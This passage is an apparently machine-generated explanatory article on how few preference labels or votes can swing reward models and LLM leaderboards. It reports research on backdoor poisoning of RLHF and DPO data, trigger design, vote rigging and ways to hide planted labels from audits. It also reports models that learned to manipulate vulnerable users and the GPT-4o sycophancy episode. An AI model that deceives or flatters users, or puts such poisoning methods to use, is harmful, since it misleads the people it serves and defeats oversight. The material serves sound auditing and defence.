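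A different validation set can reverse the result. When Min and colleagues used pairs in which the longer answer had won, the AUC for detecting length bias fell from 0.80 to 0.20. The scores still separated the reversed labels from the others about as well, but the reversed ones now scored as the most helpful. Reversing a validation label reverses its gradient, so two people with opposite views on a question would produce nearly opposite lists of harmful labels.

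In the Swahili cell, a pharmacist who prefers referrals would flag the labels that favour stating a dose, while a parent who lives a day's journey from a clinic might flag the labels that favour the referral. An auditor can't use the influence function to decide which of them is right, and deleting the flagged labels would replace three annotators' preferences with one validator's.

*PRISM* (2026) shows that giving every validation example the same weight can point the scores away from the intended preference. The highest-ranked labels may then produce less improvement than labels chosen using a weighted validation set. (The paper describes a method for selecting training data and is unrelated to the preference dataset of the same name.)

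Thin cells make the problem worse because they rarely have spare labels for validation, and borrowing labels from elsewhere is risky. When Min and colleagues replaced their HH-RLHF validation pairs with 145 from HelpSteer2, which has different kinds of prompts and uses answers from a newer model, the AUC fell to 0.62, about as good as looking for labels that the reward model found hard to predict. A validation set of English medication questions could fail in the same way when used to check labels on Swahili ones.

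An auditor can measure how much the ranking of suspect labels depends on the validators by having several people label the same validation pairs and calculating a separate ranking from each person's choices. If ten Swahili speakers' choices produce lists of suspects that mostly overlap, those suspects are worth checking by hand. If the lists differ, the pairs probably involve a real disagreement, and the auditor should not delete any label based on one list alone. After any deletion, the auditor should test the retrained model on pairs from people who did not contribute to the validation set, since a model filtered to satisfy one pharmacist will do well on that pharmacist's questions.

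## Removing or flipping a few labels to see what changes

Influence scores can point to suspicious labels, but they only estimate what would happen if those labels were removed. A direct test removes or flips a chosen set of labels, refits the model and checks whether the conclusion changes. The conclusion might be that a model tells Swahili-speaking parents a paracetamol dose, or that one chatbot ranks above another. Whether it changes depends heavily on how the auditor chooses the set.

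### Choosing which labels to remove

The Swahili medication cell has 22 labels for stating a dose and 18 for referring the parent to a health worker. As before, suppose the busiest annotator gave 20 of the dose labels and 12 of the referral labels.

| Labels removed | Dose and referral labels left | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Five at random | about 19 and 16 | dose, 96% of the time |
| All 32 from the busiest annotator | 2 and 6 | referral |
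| The whole cell | none | depends on neighbouring cells |
| The five most damaging | 17 and 18 | referral |

Removing labels at random shows whether a slightly smaller sample would probably have led to the same conclusion. Removing one annotator's labels shows whether the conclusion depends on that person, and removing a cell shows what the model would infer from the rest of the dataset. The worst-case set contains the labels whose removal does most to overturn the conclusion, so it shows how little of the data the conclusion depends on.

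Flipping a label has a larger effect than removing it because the other side also gains a label. Reversing the majority in this cell would take three flips or five removals. Removal is easier to justify, since the developer might never have collected those labels, whereas a flipped label records a choice that nobody made.

In an isolated cell, an auditor can find the worst-case set by counting. On a leaderboard, each vote can affect every model's score, and there are far too many sets to try. MIT News' *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* (2026) gives the example of removing 57 votes from 57,000, and there are more than 10^194 ways to choose those 57.

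### Searching for the worst-case votes

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a fast way to search for small sets of votes whose removal changes the top rankings. It applies the method to leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), which use the Bradley-Terry model to calculate a single score for each language model from the votes, without taking the prompt into account. Chatbot Arena counts each tie as one win and one loss, and counts every clear result twice so that it has the same total weight as a tie.

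The search has five steps:

1. Fit the scores to all the votes and note which models are in the top k places.
2. Pair each of these models with each model outside the top k, starting with the pair whose scores are closest.
3. Estimate how removing each vote would change the gap between the pair's scores.
4. Select the votes whose removal would shrink the gap most, up to a limit such as 1% of the data.
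5. Remove those votes and fit all the scores again. If the two models have changed places, stop and report the votes. Otherwise, go on to the next pair.

The third step uses influence scores. For vote n, the estimate is

change in gap from removing vote n ≈ −vᵀ · H⁻¹ · xₙ · ( yₙ − pₙ )

Here v represents the pair being compared, with 1 for model i, −1 for model j and 0 for every other model. The vector xₙ represents the two models in vote n in the same way. yₙ is 1 if the first of them won and 0 if it lost, and pₙ is the fitted probability that the first one wins. The Hessian, H, now has only about one row per language model, so a computer can invert it easily.

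The last factor measures how surprising the result is. If a strong model should beat a weak one 95% of the time, its loss has a surprise of 0.95, compared with 0.5 for a loss in an even match. Upsets therefore tend to be among the most influential votes. On a dataset of about 50,000 votes, Huang and colleagues tested the top place and the top five in under three minutes on a personal computer.

### How few votes decide first place

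On Chatbot Arena, removing two of 57,477 votes swapped the top two models, both preview versions of GPT-4. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five, and removing one changed which were in the top ten. The table shows how many removals changed first place on each leaderboard, including two sports leaderboards added for comparison.

| Leaderboard | Judge | Votes or games removed | Share |
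|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | people | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | none | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI rater | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | people | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | people | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | people | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI rater | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis | none | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
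| MT-bench | people | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of each dataset 100 times. The leader stayed the same in every trial on every leaderboard except the human-judged Chatbot Arena, where it kept first place in 77 of the 100 trials even though each one removed about 575 votes. A developer who tested only random removal could easily miss that two particular votes decided the result.

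LMArena also publishes rankings that allow for sampling error, in which a model shares first place unless another model's confidence interval lies entirely above its own. This makes the Chatbot Arena ranking more stable, but removing 29 votes (0.05%) still let another model join those in first place. The intervals come from resampling the votes at random, which assumes that the votes are independent. This is doubtful when the same visitors vote repeatedly.

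MT-bench was the most robust of the language model leaderboards. Its 80 questions test skills such as mathematics and reasoning, and most of its human judges were graduate students. Huang and colleagues suggest that these careful questions and expert judges may explain its robustness. The questions may matter more than the judges, because MT-bench was also fairly robust with an AI rater. But MT-bench compares only six models, so a wide gap between the best two may be enough to explain its robustness. Across all the leaderboards, neither human nor AI judgments were consistently more fragile.

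### The two deciding votes

In both votes that decided first place on Chatbot Arena, one of the leading GPT-4 models lost to a much weaker model. One user had asked how to package Python classes for others to install, and the other had asked for C++ projects to put on a student's CV. The researchers showed the answers to GPT-5.1, which rated the GPT-4 answer clearly better each time. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, told MIT News that the users might have clicked on the wrong answer, not paid attention or been unsure.

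These votes may well be mistakes, but the search tends to pick upsets, so on any leaderboard it will tend to find votes that look like mistakes. Since the scores ignore the prompts, removing a different loss to the same weak model would have had the same effect. The other leading model may also have lost some votes it should have won. Deleting only the upsets that hurt one of the two would bias the ranking, so an auditor should use the result to judge how close the contest is, not to decide which votes to delete.

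### Near ties persist as data grow

Both leaders took part in many comparisons on Chatbot Arena, and one of them, GPT-4-1106-preview, took part in more than any other model. Two votes could still swap them because their scores were almost equal. Counting labels would not reveal how close the scores were.

To test this explanation, Huang and colleagues removed every vote involving the second-placed model. Changing the leader then took 38 removals instead of two. When they removed the models from second to fifth place, it took 63 removals. The gap between the scores therefore matters a great deal, although 63 votes is only 0.1% of the original data.

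Collecting more votes would not necessarily help. In the simplest case, with only two options, suppose that a share p of n labels favours A. Reversing the majority takes slightly more than n · (2p − 1) removals, and dividing by n gives

share of labels to remove ≈ 2p − 1

The fraction of labels that must be removed to reverse a result hardly depends on the total number of labels. If 1,000 labels split 501 to 499 in favour of A, removing three of A's labels reverses the result. With ten million labels split in the same proportion, it takes 20,001 removals, which is still only about 0.2%. A's lead in the larger sample would be more than six standard errors, leaving almost no doubt that A is slightly more popular, but it would still depend on that small fraction of the labels.

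*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, a 2026 ICML keynote, reports in its abstract that, in general, sensitivity to removing a few data points depends on the signal-to-noise ratio and does not disappear as data accumulate. It adds that many conclusions from other data analyses are robust.

The Swahili cell is thin, with only 40 labels from three people. The true balance of opinion is therefore uncertain, and labels from new people could show that most Swahili speakers clearly prefer one answer. But in a near tie, where opinion really is divided 50.1% to 49.9%, more labels will only confirm that split.

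### Does it matter which of two equals wins?

Swapping two nearly equal models arguably does little harm. A company that picked the wrong GPT-4 preview would probably have noticed no difference. Similarly, removing 17 of almost 110,000 NBA games changed the top team, but few people would conclude that the league's results are meaningless. Huang and colleagues suggest that the best teams are close in skill.

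The reply is convincing for someone choosing between those two models, but not for someone who takes first place as proof of better performance. Broderick told MIT News that if the top ranking depends on two or three votes, nobody can assume the top model will consistently do better in use.

Reversing a 501-to-499 majority in the labels hardly changes how often the trained model gives each answer. But if a developer generates several answers and always shows the one with the highest score, a tiny change in the scores can replace one answer with another every time.

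An older experiment suggests that a reward model also learns little from labels on close comparisons. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) estimated the strength of each preference by having several models vote on it, then sorted the dataset by strength, divided it into tenths and trained a separate reward model on each. The models trained on ambiguous comparisons were about as accurate as guessing, and those trained on the labels with the lowest estimated strength, which were mostly wrong, did worse. These accuracies are averages over a whole validation set, so they don't rule out a large effect on one rare topic.

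### When the search finds nothing

Huang and colleagues use the approximation only to choose which votes to try removing. They then refit the scores without those votes, so any change in the ranking they report is certain, and anyone with the data can repeat the calculation. In all nine datasets, refitting produced the change that the approximation had predicted.

If the search finds no such set, one may still exist, because the approximation may have selected the wrong votes and refitting tests only the votes it selected. For the same reason, the counts in the table are upper limits on the number of removals needed, and fewer than 92 might be enough on MT-bench.

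The best-known cause of such failures is masking, in which several labels have a large effect together although none seems important alone. The cell with ten unanimous labels for A is a simple example, because the sum of their influence scores was far smaller than their combined effect. A search could miss such a group and choose labels that look more influential individually.

Huang and colleagues also describe a more accurate estimate, the one-step Newton approximation, which allows for how strongly a label affects its own prediction. In a cell with a single label, it corrects the predicted change from −0.69 to the true −1.63. But it does not remove masking. Adding up the new estimates for the ten unanimous labels raises the predicted drop only from 0.79 to 0.86, when the true drop is 3.36.

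A stepwise search would catch more cases. It removes the most influential label, refits the model, recalculates every score and repeats. Huang and colleagues left this for future work because they needed only one confirmed example to show that fragile leaderboards exist. Showing that a result is safe is harder, so an auditor who wants to do that should use the stepwise search, at least on important cells.

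### Flipping 1,000 labels on unsafe answers

Movva and colleagues ran a similar test on a reward model. They used WIMHF's refusal feature to find the LMArena comparisons that most clearly set a refusal against an unsafe answer, flipped the labels on up to 1,000 of them, and trained a three-billion-parameter Llama reward model on the modified data.

They then tested the reward model on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that requires picking the best of four answers, so guessing scores 25%. Trained on the original labels, the model scored 8.9% on the safety questions, worse than guessing, because it had learned to prefer unsafe answers. After 1,000 flips, it scored 46.2%. Its accuracy in other areas, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the margin of error.

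The flipped labels were a small part of the data. Movva and colleagues combined two LMArena releases, one with about 100,000 comparisons and a newer one with 128,287 (Stanford AIMS Lab, *Arena 140K*). The flips affected at least 0.4% of these labels. Their share of the actual training set was higher, because the researchers left out non-English prompts, which make up almost half of LMArena's recent data, and questions with objectively correct answers. The share was about 0.9% if half of the comparisons remained, and about 1.8% if a quarter did.

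This is strong evidence that a small, well-chosen set of labels can change a reward model's behaviour on one subject. It does not show that a handful of labels can, because 1,000 is far more than the two that decided first place on Chatbot Arena. The reward model was also still unsafe after the flips, choosing the wrong answer on more than half of the safety questions. The experiment did not train a chatbot with the reward model, so the effect on a chatbot is unknown.

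The same flips changed the leaderboard. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the models' Elo ratings, the scale LMArena uses, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. On the usual Elo scale, a gain of 112 points turns an even match into one the model wins 66% of the time. The ranking therefore depended partly on whether votes for unsafe answers should count in a model's favour, which is a question of values rather than sampling error.

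### From leaderboards to trained models

Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who was not involved in the leaderboard study, told MIT News that seeing how few preferences could change a fine-tuned model might encourage more thoughtful data collection. Huang and colleagues did not measure how many preferences that would take, because they studied rankings of existing models and did not train any.

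These results partly carry over to reward models, which use the same Bradley-Terry rule, so the order of two nearly equal scores is just as easy to reverse. But a leaderboard estimates a single score per model from thousands of votes, while a reward model has to score answers to prompts it has never seen. It does this using shared features, which can dilute one label's effect or spread it to other topics. Early stopping also weakens a single label's effect on a reward model, whereas a leaderboard's scores fit the votes as closely as possible.

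Testing a trained model takes more work than testing a leaderboard. Fitting a leaderboard twice to the same votes gives the same scores, so any change after removing votes must come from the removal. Two neural networks trained on the same labels can differ because training involves chance, so an auditor has to train several models with the selected labels and several without them.

The auditor also needs a control. For the Swahili cell, the auditor would remove the five labels that seem most responsible for the model stating a dose and, in a separate test, remove five random labels from the same cell. If the model states a dose less often only after the first removal, and does so in most of the training runs, its behaviour depends on those five labels. If both removals have the same effect, the cause is probably the smaller amount of data.

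### Leaving out one annotator at a time

When an auditor suspects a particular annotator more than a set of labels, the natural test is to train a model without that annotator's labels and compare it with the original. The control is a model trained with the same number of labels removed at random from the same cells. In the invented dataset, testing all 200 annotators would take 200 training runs, plus the controls.

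Removing several annotators at once takes fewer training runs than removing them one at a time. An auditor could borrow the design that Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova used to study memorisation, training 25 models and leaving each annotator out of five. Each run would leave out 40 of the 200 annotators. For each annotator, the auditor would then compare the average behaviour of the five models trained without that annotator's labels with the average of the other 20.

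This design is cheaper but less precise. Suppose the rate at which the model states a dose varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of 5 points:

10 · √( 1/5 + 1/20 ) = 5

Effects smaller than about 10 points could easily be noise, and with 200 annotators, around ten would appear to have larger effects by chance. The auditor should treat the results as a list of annotators to check, and retrain separately without each of the main ones.

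Published examples that remove one preference annotator at a time are hard to find. OpenAI's researchers left out groups of annotators when they tested the InstructGPT reward models. Geva, Goldberg and Berant left out individuals, but these people wrote questions rather than compared answers. Movva and colleagues came close, using the Community Alignment dataset. They fitted a general model of preferences on the less active half of the annotators, then adapted it to each of the more active ones. Adapting a single feature, whether an answer used paragraphs or a list, raised the AUC for a person's remaining choices by up to 1.1 percentage points. The test adapted only this feature, so it may have missed other ways in which the more active annotators differed from the rest.

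Their analysis also offers a way to estimate an annotator's importance without retraining a neural network. It gives each person a separate coefficient for a feature and assumes that these coefficients follow a normal distribution:

annotator's coefficient ~ Normal( β, τ² )

β is the average preference, and τ is its standard deviation between people. For paragraphs over lists, β was −0.37 and τ was 0.42. Most annotators preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. No other feature divided people nearly as much.

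Removing one of the thousands of people who labelled Community Alignment would hardly change the average. But in a cell with an effective number of 1.5 annotators, such as the Swahili one, the average coefficient would have a standard error of 0.42 / √1.5, or 0.34, which is almost as large as the preference. If one person had supplied all the cell's labels, there would be an 18% chance that the model would learn from them to prefer paragraphs when most people prefer a list.

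## Saboteurs and heavy users who supply the deciding labels

An annotator with unusual tastes can unintentionally change what a model learns in a cell with few labels. When someone does this on purpose, security researchers call it data poisoning. Poisoning experiments also help researchers study honest labels, because they know exactly which labels they altered and can train a model on the unaltered labels for comparison.

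### Planting labels in HH-RLHF

Most of these experiments create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular word or phrase, called the trigger. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) imagined an annotator who adds a secret trigger word to harmful requests and marks the more harmful answer as better. They altered some of the roughly 42,500 comparisons in the harmless portion of HH-RLHF this way and trained reward models on the result.

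Altering 0.5% of the comparisons, or about 212, was enough to corrupt a reward model with seven billion parameters. When the trigger was present, the model scored the safer answer higher in only 42.5% of test pairs, down from 73%. Without the trigger, its accuracy stayed at about 74%, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

The chatbot trained against these scores was harder to corrupt. The backdoor survived reinforcement learning only when the researchers altered 5% of the comparisons, or about 2,100. They needed only 3% if they ran reinforcement learning for two epochs instead of one, or if they targeted a single harmful topic.

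One prolific annotator could supply this many labels. HH-RLHF's busiest crowdworkers each supplied about 4% of its labels on average. If their work was spread evenly over the dataset, a saboteur among them would have had eight times the labels needed to corrupt the reward model. That would still have been slightly fewer than Rando and Tramèr needed to corrupt the chatbot.

DPO may be easier to corrupt. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, used the same comparisons and had GPT-4 rate the trained model's answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. Altering a random 4% of the pairs produced a rating of 3.43. Altering only 0.5% produced almost the same rating, 3.42, when the researchers used a model trained on the clean data to choose the pairs likely to matter most.

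Those ratings come from models trained for five epochs. After two epochs, the chosen 0.5% produced a rating of only 2.09, compared with about 2 when the researchers altered almost nothing. The choice of pairs also depended on the model, and the list for Llama barely overlapped with those for the other two. An annotator without access to the developer's model would probably do little better than choosing at random.

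### Why triggers make sabotage easier

A saboteur who uses a trigger creates a cell that contains only their own labels. Those labels all agree, and honest labels elsewhere in the dataset do little to counteract them. Without a trigger, reversed labels compete with honest ones on the same question. In a cell split 600 to 400, reversing 0.5% of the labels changes the split to 595 to 405 at most, which hardly affects the scores.

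Pathmanathan and colleagues found the same contrast. Without adding a trigger, they had to reverse the labels on 25% of the pairs, even when they chose the most influential ones. This had about the same effect as reversing a random 50%.

Sabotage without a trigger can work with far fewer labels if the honest ones rarely bear on the behaviour. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, planted traits such as overconfidence and formality in Dolci, an open dataset for training chatbots. They rewrote the example answers for 5% of the prompts in the data the model learned to imitate, and added preference pairs favouring the trait for 5% of the prompts in the DPO data. This taught an eight-billion-parameter Llama model each trait. Most other pairs in Dolci probably had little to do with overconfidence, whereas nearly every honest label in the harmless portion of HH-RLHF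 counts against harmful answers.

A saboteur would need only three reversed labels, and no trigger, in the Swahili medication cell. This is a prediction from the arithmetic, since none of these experiments planted labels in a cell that small.

### Planted examples in two training stages

Bhalla and colleagues altered both stages because preference training can hardly teach a behaviour that the model never shows. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, poisoned only the earlier stage. They planted a backdoor in the examples that a model learned to imitate, then trained the model on clean preference data. Both DPO and reinforcement learning reduced the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero.

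When labels were planted only in the preference data, the backdoor worked every time under DPO once 2% of the pairs were reversed, but failed even at 5% with a separate reward model. Rando and Tramèr had succeeded at 5%, but they had also used their altered data in the imitation stage. This may explain part of the difference, although they report that their attack works without doing so.

Attacking both stages together took far fewer examples. With about 22 planted examples in the imitation data and at most 1% of the preference pairs, the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time under DPO. With a reward model, an attack using 5% of the preference pairs failed without planted imitation examples but succeeded with 90 of them. A developer who tested each dataset separately could therefore conclude that both were safe.

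| Study | Training method | Preference pairs altered | Backdoor in the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | reward model and reinforcement learning | 5% | yes |
| Sanderson and colleagues | reward model and reinforcement learning | 5% | no |
| Sanderson and colleagues | the same, with 90 planted imitation examples | 5% | yes |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | DPO, random pairs | 4–5% | yes |
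| Pathmanathan and colleagues | DPO, chosen pairs | 0.5% | yes, after several epochs |
| Sanderson and colleagues | DPO | 2% | yes, every time |

These percentages don't reliably apply to other models. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) altered 3% of HH-RLHF so that a trigger would make models mention a particular company or political topic. Across 22 models, the average increase in mentions ranged from less than 1 to 82 percentage points, and larger models were not consistently safer.

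A model can also fit the planted labels without adopting the behaviour. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) trained a Qwen model for one epoch of DPO on preference pairs, 10% of which were planted. The model then preferred the planted answer in 99.6% of the planted pairs, up from 1.3%, but it gave such answers to new prompts much less reliably. Auditors should therefore test what the model writes as well as which of two answers it prefers.

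### Whether the number or the share matters

Most studies of preference data can't show whether a backdoor requires a fixed share of the labels or a fixed number, because researchers kept the dataset size fixed and the two rose together. In a dataset of a million labels, a saboteur would need 50,000 if a backdoor requires 5%, but the 2,100 that worked on HH-RLHF might still be enough if it requires a fixed number.

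Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, varied the number of poisoned samples separately from their share of the training data, in kinds of training other than preference training. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on ordinary text, and planted documents that taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger. One hundred documents were too few, but about 250 worked at every model size, although the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

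The number of planted examples was also the main factor when they trained a finished chatbot on example answers. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many planted ones the backdoor needed. Most of the extra examples were harmless requests, which had little bearing on how the model should respond to a harmful one.

For preference training, the best evidence comes from Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*. They mixed planted ratings that favoured false financial news with ordinary ratings on other subjects. After training on 100 planted ratings and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false statement from a pair 73% of the time, up from 34% before training. The number of planted ratings mattered more than their share of the total.

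Rando and Tramèr leaned toward the opposite view, because altering 3% of the labels and training for two epochs produced a weaker backdoor than altering 5% and training for one. But this compares repeated examples with new ones in a dataset of the same size, so it doesn't test whether 2,100 altered labels would still work among a million.

The results are easier to reconcile if we measure the saboteur's share among the labels that bear on the same choice. Adding honest labels to the Swahili medication cell would lower the saboteur's share there, while adding a million programming comparisons would leave it unchanged.

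### When clean data strengthen planted data

Diluting suspicious labels with clean ones works in the Swahili cell if there is no trigger. Suppose the labels were split 22–18 in favour of stating a dose, and a saboteur changed the split to 19–21. If the developer adds 100 labels from other Swahili speakers, 55 of them for the dose, the split becomes 74–66. With β at 0.1, the added labels would raise how often the model states a dose from 27% to 76%.

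Diluting planted data with clean data can strengthen its effect when the planted data contain a trigger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, none containing a German word. Every request for these lists included the name Michael. Another copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered ordinary questions in German. When they added 100,000 lists that a copy without the German instruction had written for users with other names or no name, the newly trained model answered in German on 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael, and still answered everyone else in English.

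Training for longer on the planted lists alone didn't have this effect. The clean examples had to resemble the planted ones, and replacing the clean examples with general instructions reduced the German answers to zero. Clarke and colleagues found similar effects without hidden signals, including in an image classifier and in a test involving harmful answers. In that test, mixing in clean examples raised the rate of harmful answers when the trigger was present from 6.7% to 15.7%.

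They explain the effect with a simple regression. In the planted data, the task and the trigger always occur together, so the model can attribute the unusual behaviour to either, and it mostly attributes it to the task. Clean examples show that the task alone doesn't go with the behaviour, which leaves the trigger. The fraction L of the behaviour that the model shows on other prompts containing the trigger is

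L = 1 / ( 1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q · n_c) )

Here n_p is the number of planted examples and n_c is the number of clean ones. The similarity q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data from the same task. The constant a measures how strongly training resists attributing the behaviour to the task, and c, which is much larger, measures how strongly it resists attributing the behaviour to the trigger.

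The researchers use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as illustrative values. With these, 5,000 planted examples alone give L = 3%. Adding 100,000 matching clean examples raises L to 76%, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 3%. With only 500 planted examples, adding the matching clean examples raises L to 25%.

The English labels had the same role as the clean data in the earlier two-weight example. An annotator's habitual phrasing could also act as a trigger, since models can learn to recognise prolific annotators by their writing. If it does, everyone else's labels would help the model learn to apply that annotator's preferences only to users who write similarly. Nobody seems to have tested this on preference labels.

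Clarke and colleagues trained models with four and eight billion parameters to imitate examples, so their percentages may not apply to RLHF. Honest labels on the same question remain the best remedy for a biased cell, but the study's results still imply that a developer who suspects a trigger should remove the suspect batch instead of trying to outnumber it.

### Votes from ordinary users

A chatbot's users can rate its answers without the contract and supervisor that a paid annotator usually has, although they can't write the answers themselves. Hillel and colleagues simulated an attack in which a user gets the model to produce a false statement some of the time and gives it a thumbs-up whenever it does. If the developer trains on these ratings, the model changes for every user.

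With 200 planted ratings among 2,000, a seven-billion-parameter model accepted claims about an invented animal in 65% of two-way choices, up from 5%. It did not repeat the planted claims in answers to an open question about the animal, even with 2,000 planted ratings among 5,000. With 5,000 planted ratings among 10,000, it repeated them in 16% of its answers.

The model's code was easier to influence. The same 200 ratings led the model to leave out a standard security check in 60% of its answers to open programming requests. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to reinforce something a model already does sometimes than to teach it a new fact. The effect was much weaker with DPO, at 11% in two-way choices and 5% in open answers. The attacker in these experiments was also simulated, and the ordinary ratings came from the UltraFeedback dataset, so no one has yet shown that one person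 can change a commercial chatbot this way.

Users can also cause harm without intending to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users described a problem such as a temptation to take drugs. Most rated sound advice highly, but 2% gave a thumbs-up when the model encouraged the harmful choice.

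The model learned to encourage those users and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It told the two groups apart by background details, such as signs that a user depended heavily on the chatbot. A user's vulnerability came to serve as a trigger, although no saboteur had chosen one. The other 98% of users may have helped the model learn when to behave differently, much as clean examples did in the work of Clarke and colleagues.

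Mixing in safety data, including HH-RLHF, did little to stop this, even when it made up 75% of the training data. The safety data did improve the model's scores on safety benchmarks, which made the problem harder to notice. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from training helped more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. In a separate booking task, the model trained on filtered conversations stopped lying about failed bookings and started discouraging users from travelling.

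The minority in this experiment was unusually consistent, because the researchers had instructed a language model to play it. Real users would be less predictable, and their signs of vulnerability would be less clear. But 2% of a popular chatbot's users could be millions of people.

### The April 2025 sycophancy rollback

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI reports that user ratings contributed to an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. The company says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later.

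The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said such ratings can favour agreeable answers, which probably made the problem worse. But it had made several other changes at the same time, including to how the model used memory and recent data. It initially judged that these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

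An invented example shows how a modest new signal can change which answer a model favours. Suppose the main signal puts an honest answer 0.2 points ahead of a flattering one, while user ratings put the flattering answer 0.5 points ahead. If the ratings have a weight of 0.3, the honest answer leads by 0.05. With β at 0.1 and a starting model that gives both answers equally often, the trained model gives the honest one 62% of the time. Raising the weight to 0.5 with the same ratings reduces this to 38%.

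OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The users' reactions were a poor check because the model had been trained partly to please users. OpenAI released the update because of those reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

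The company didn't report how many people supplied the ratings or how the ratings were divided among them, so the case isn't evidence that a few heavy users caused the change. It is better evidence that a widespread, mild preference for agreement can do harm once a developer gives it more weight. Chatbot Arena's voters showed a similar preference.

### Rigged votes on leaderboards

Public leaderboards give people a commercial reason to cast dishonest votes. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) simulated this on about 1.7 million past votes. With more than 190 models on the site, only about 1% of new contests involve any particular model, so voting only in its own contests is a slow way to raise its rank. Votes in contests between other models can also raise it, and by using those too, the researchers improved a model's ranking with only hundreds of new votes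 (500 would be 0.03% of the total).

If a developer trains a reward model on these votes, a vote cast to promote one company's model could also influence how other models answer.

### What an audit could detect

| Case | Sign to look for | When the sign is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator who reverses labels | other people often disagree with that person's choices | the reversals are mixed with many honest labels |
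| Backdoor | annotators' usual preference reverses after a certain phrase | the phrase is common in ordinary prompts |
| User who promotes a false claim | bursts of similar prompts from one account that dominates a cell | the votes come from many accounts over a long period |
| Rigged leaderboard | an account's votes consistently help one model | most of the votes are in other models' contests |
| Susceptible minority | answers change when only the user's background changes | nobody thought to test that group |
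| General preference for flattery | the model agrees with false claims more often after training | no single account looks unusual |

Rejudging a sample of each account's labels works well against a careless saboteur who reverses every label. If two people normally disagree on 37% of pairs, as Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers did, a second judge would disagree with about 63% of the saboteur's labels. In a sample of 50, that is about 31 disagreements instead of 18, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

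A heavy annotator who reverses a small share of their labels is much harder to catch. If someone who supplied 4,000 labels reversed 212, a second judge would disagree with 38.4% of that person's labels instead of 37%. Even if the second judge checked all 4,000, the difference would be within two standard errors. Spreading the 212 reversals over 212 accounts would also hide them, and a cap on labels per annotator wouldn't prevent that.

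Searching for phrases can also miss planted labels. Fu and colleagues used an ordinary short question as their trigger, and their models behaved almost normally without it. Influence scores could help an auditor find the planted labels, but only if the validation set contained the trigger or the behaviour it causes.

An auditor who tests a suspicious batch by training a model on it alone could find no effect, as Clarke and colleagues did. A safer test is to remove the batch from the full mixture and retrain through every later stage.

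### How far the experiments resemble real training

Commercial developers have defences that most of these experiments left out. Rando and Tramèr assumed that nobody checked the labels and that the prompts used to train the reward model were reused in reinforcement learning. A developer who used new prompts for reinforcement learning would remove most of the planted ones. Developers can also have several people judge the same pair, reject annotators who fail test questions and combine several reward signals. In the experiment by Sanderson and colleagues, clean preference training suppressed the backdoor, and such training is a normal part of building a chatbot.

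But filtering and mixing don't always help. Filters for harmful text are of little use on preference data, which are supposed to include harmful requests and answers so that annotators can reject them. Mixing data from many sources dilutes a planted label only if the other sources cover the same question, and it may supply the contrast that a backdoor needs. The experiments also used small models, mostly with 14 billion parameters or fewer, so they don't show how many labels would corrupt a current commercial model.

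A backdoor therefore seems to be a limited threat in a well-run commercial pipeline, especially if the saboteur can reach only one training stage. I would worry more about ordinary feedback on questions with few labels. A few people who sincerely prefer a bad answer would pass most fraud checks, and there might be too few other votes to outweigh theirs.

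## Collecting and weighting labels so that no few decide

Additional honest labels from more people would protect the Swahili medication cell from both saboteurs and annotators with unusual tastes. To collect them, a developer has to decide how many are enough, which comparisons people should label next and how much each label should count.

### How many labels a cell needs

Suppose a developer wants to know, to within 10 percentage points, how often Swahili speakers would prefer the referral. If every label comes from a different, randomly chosen person, the usual 95% margin of error gives

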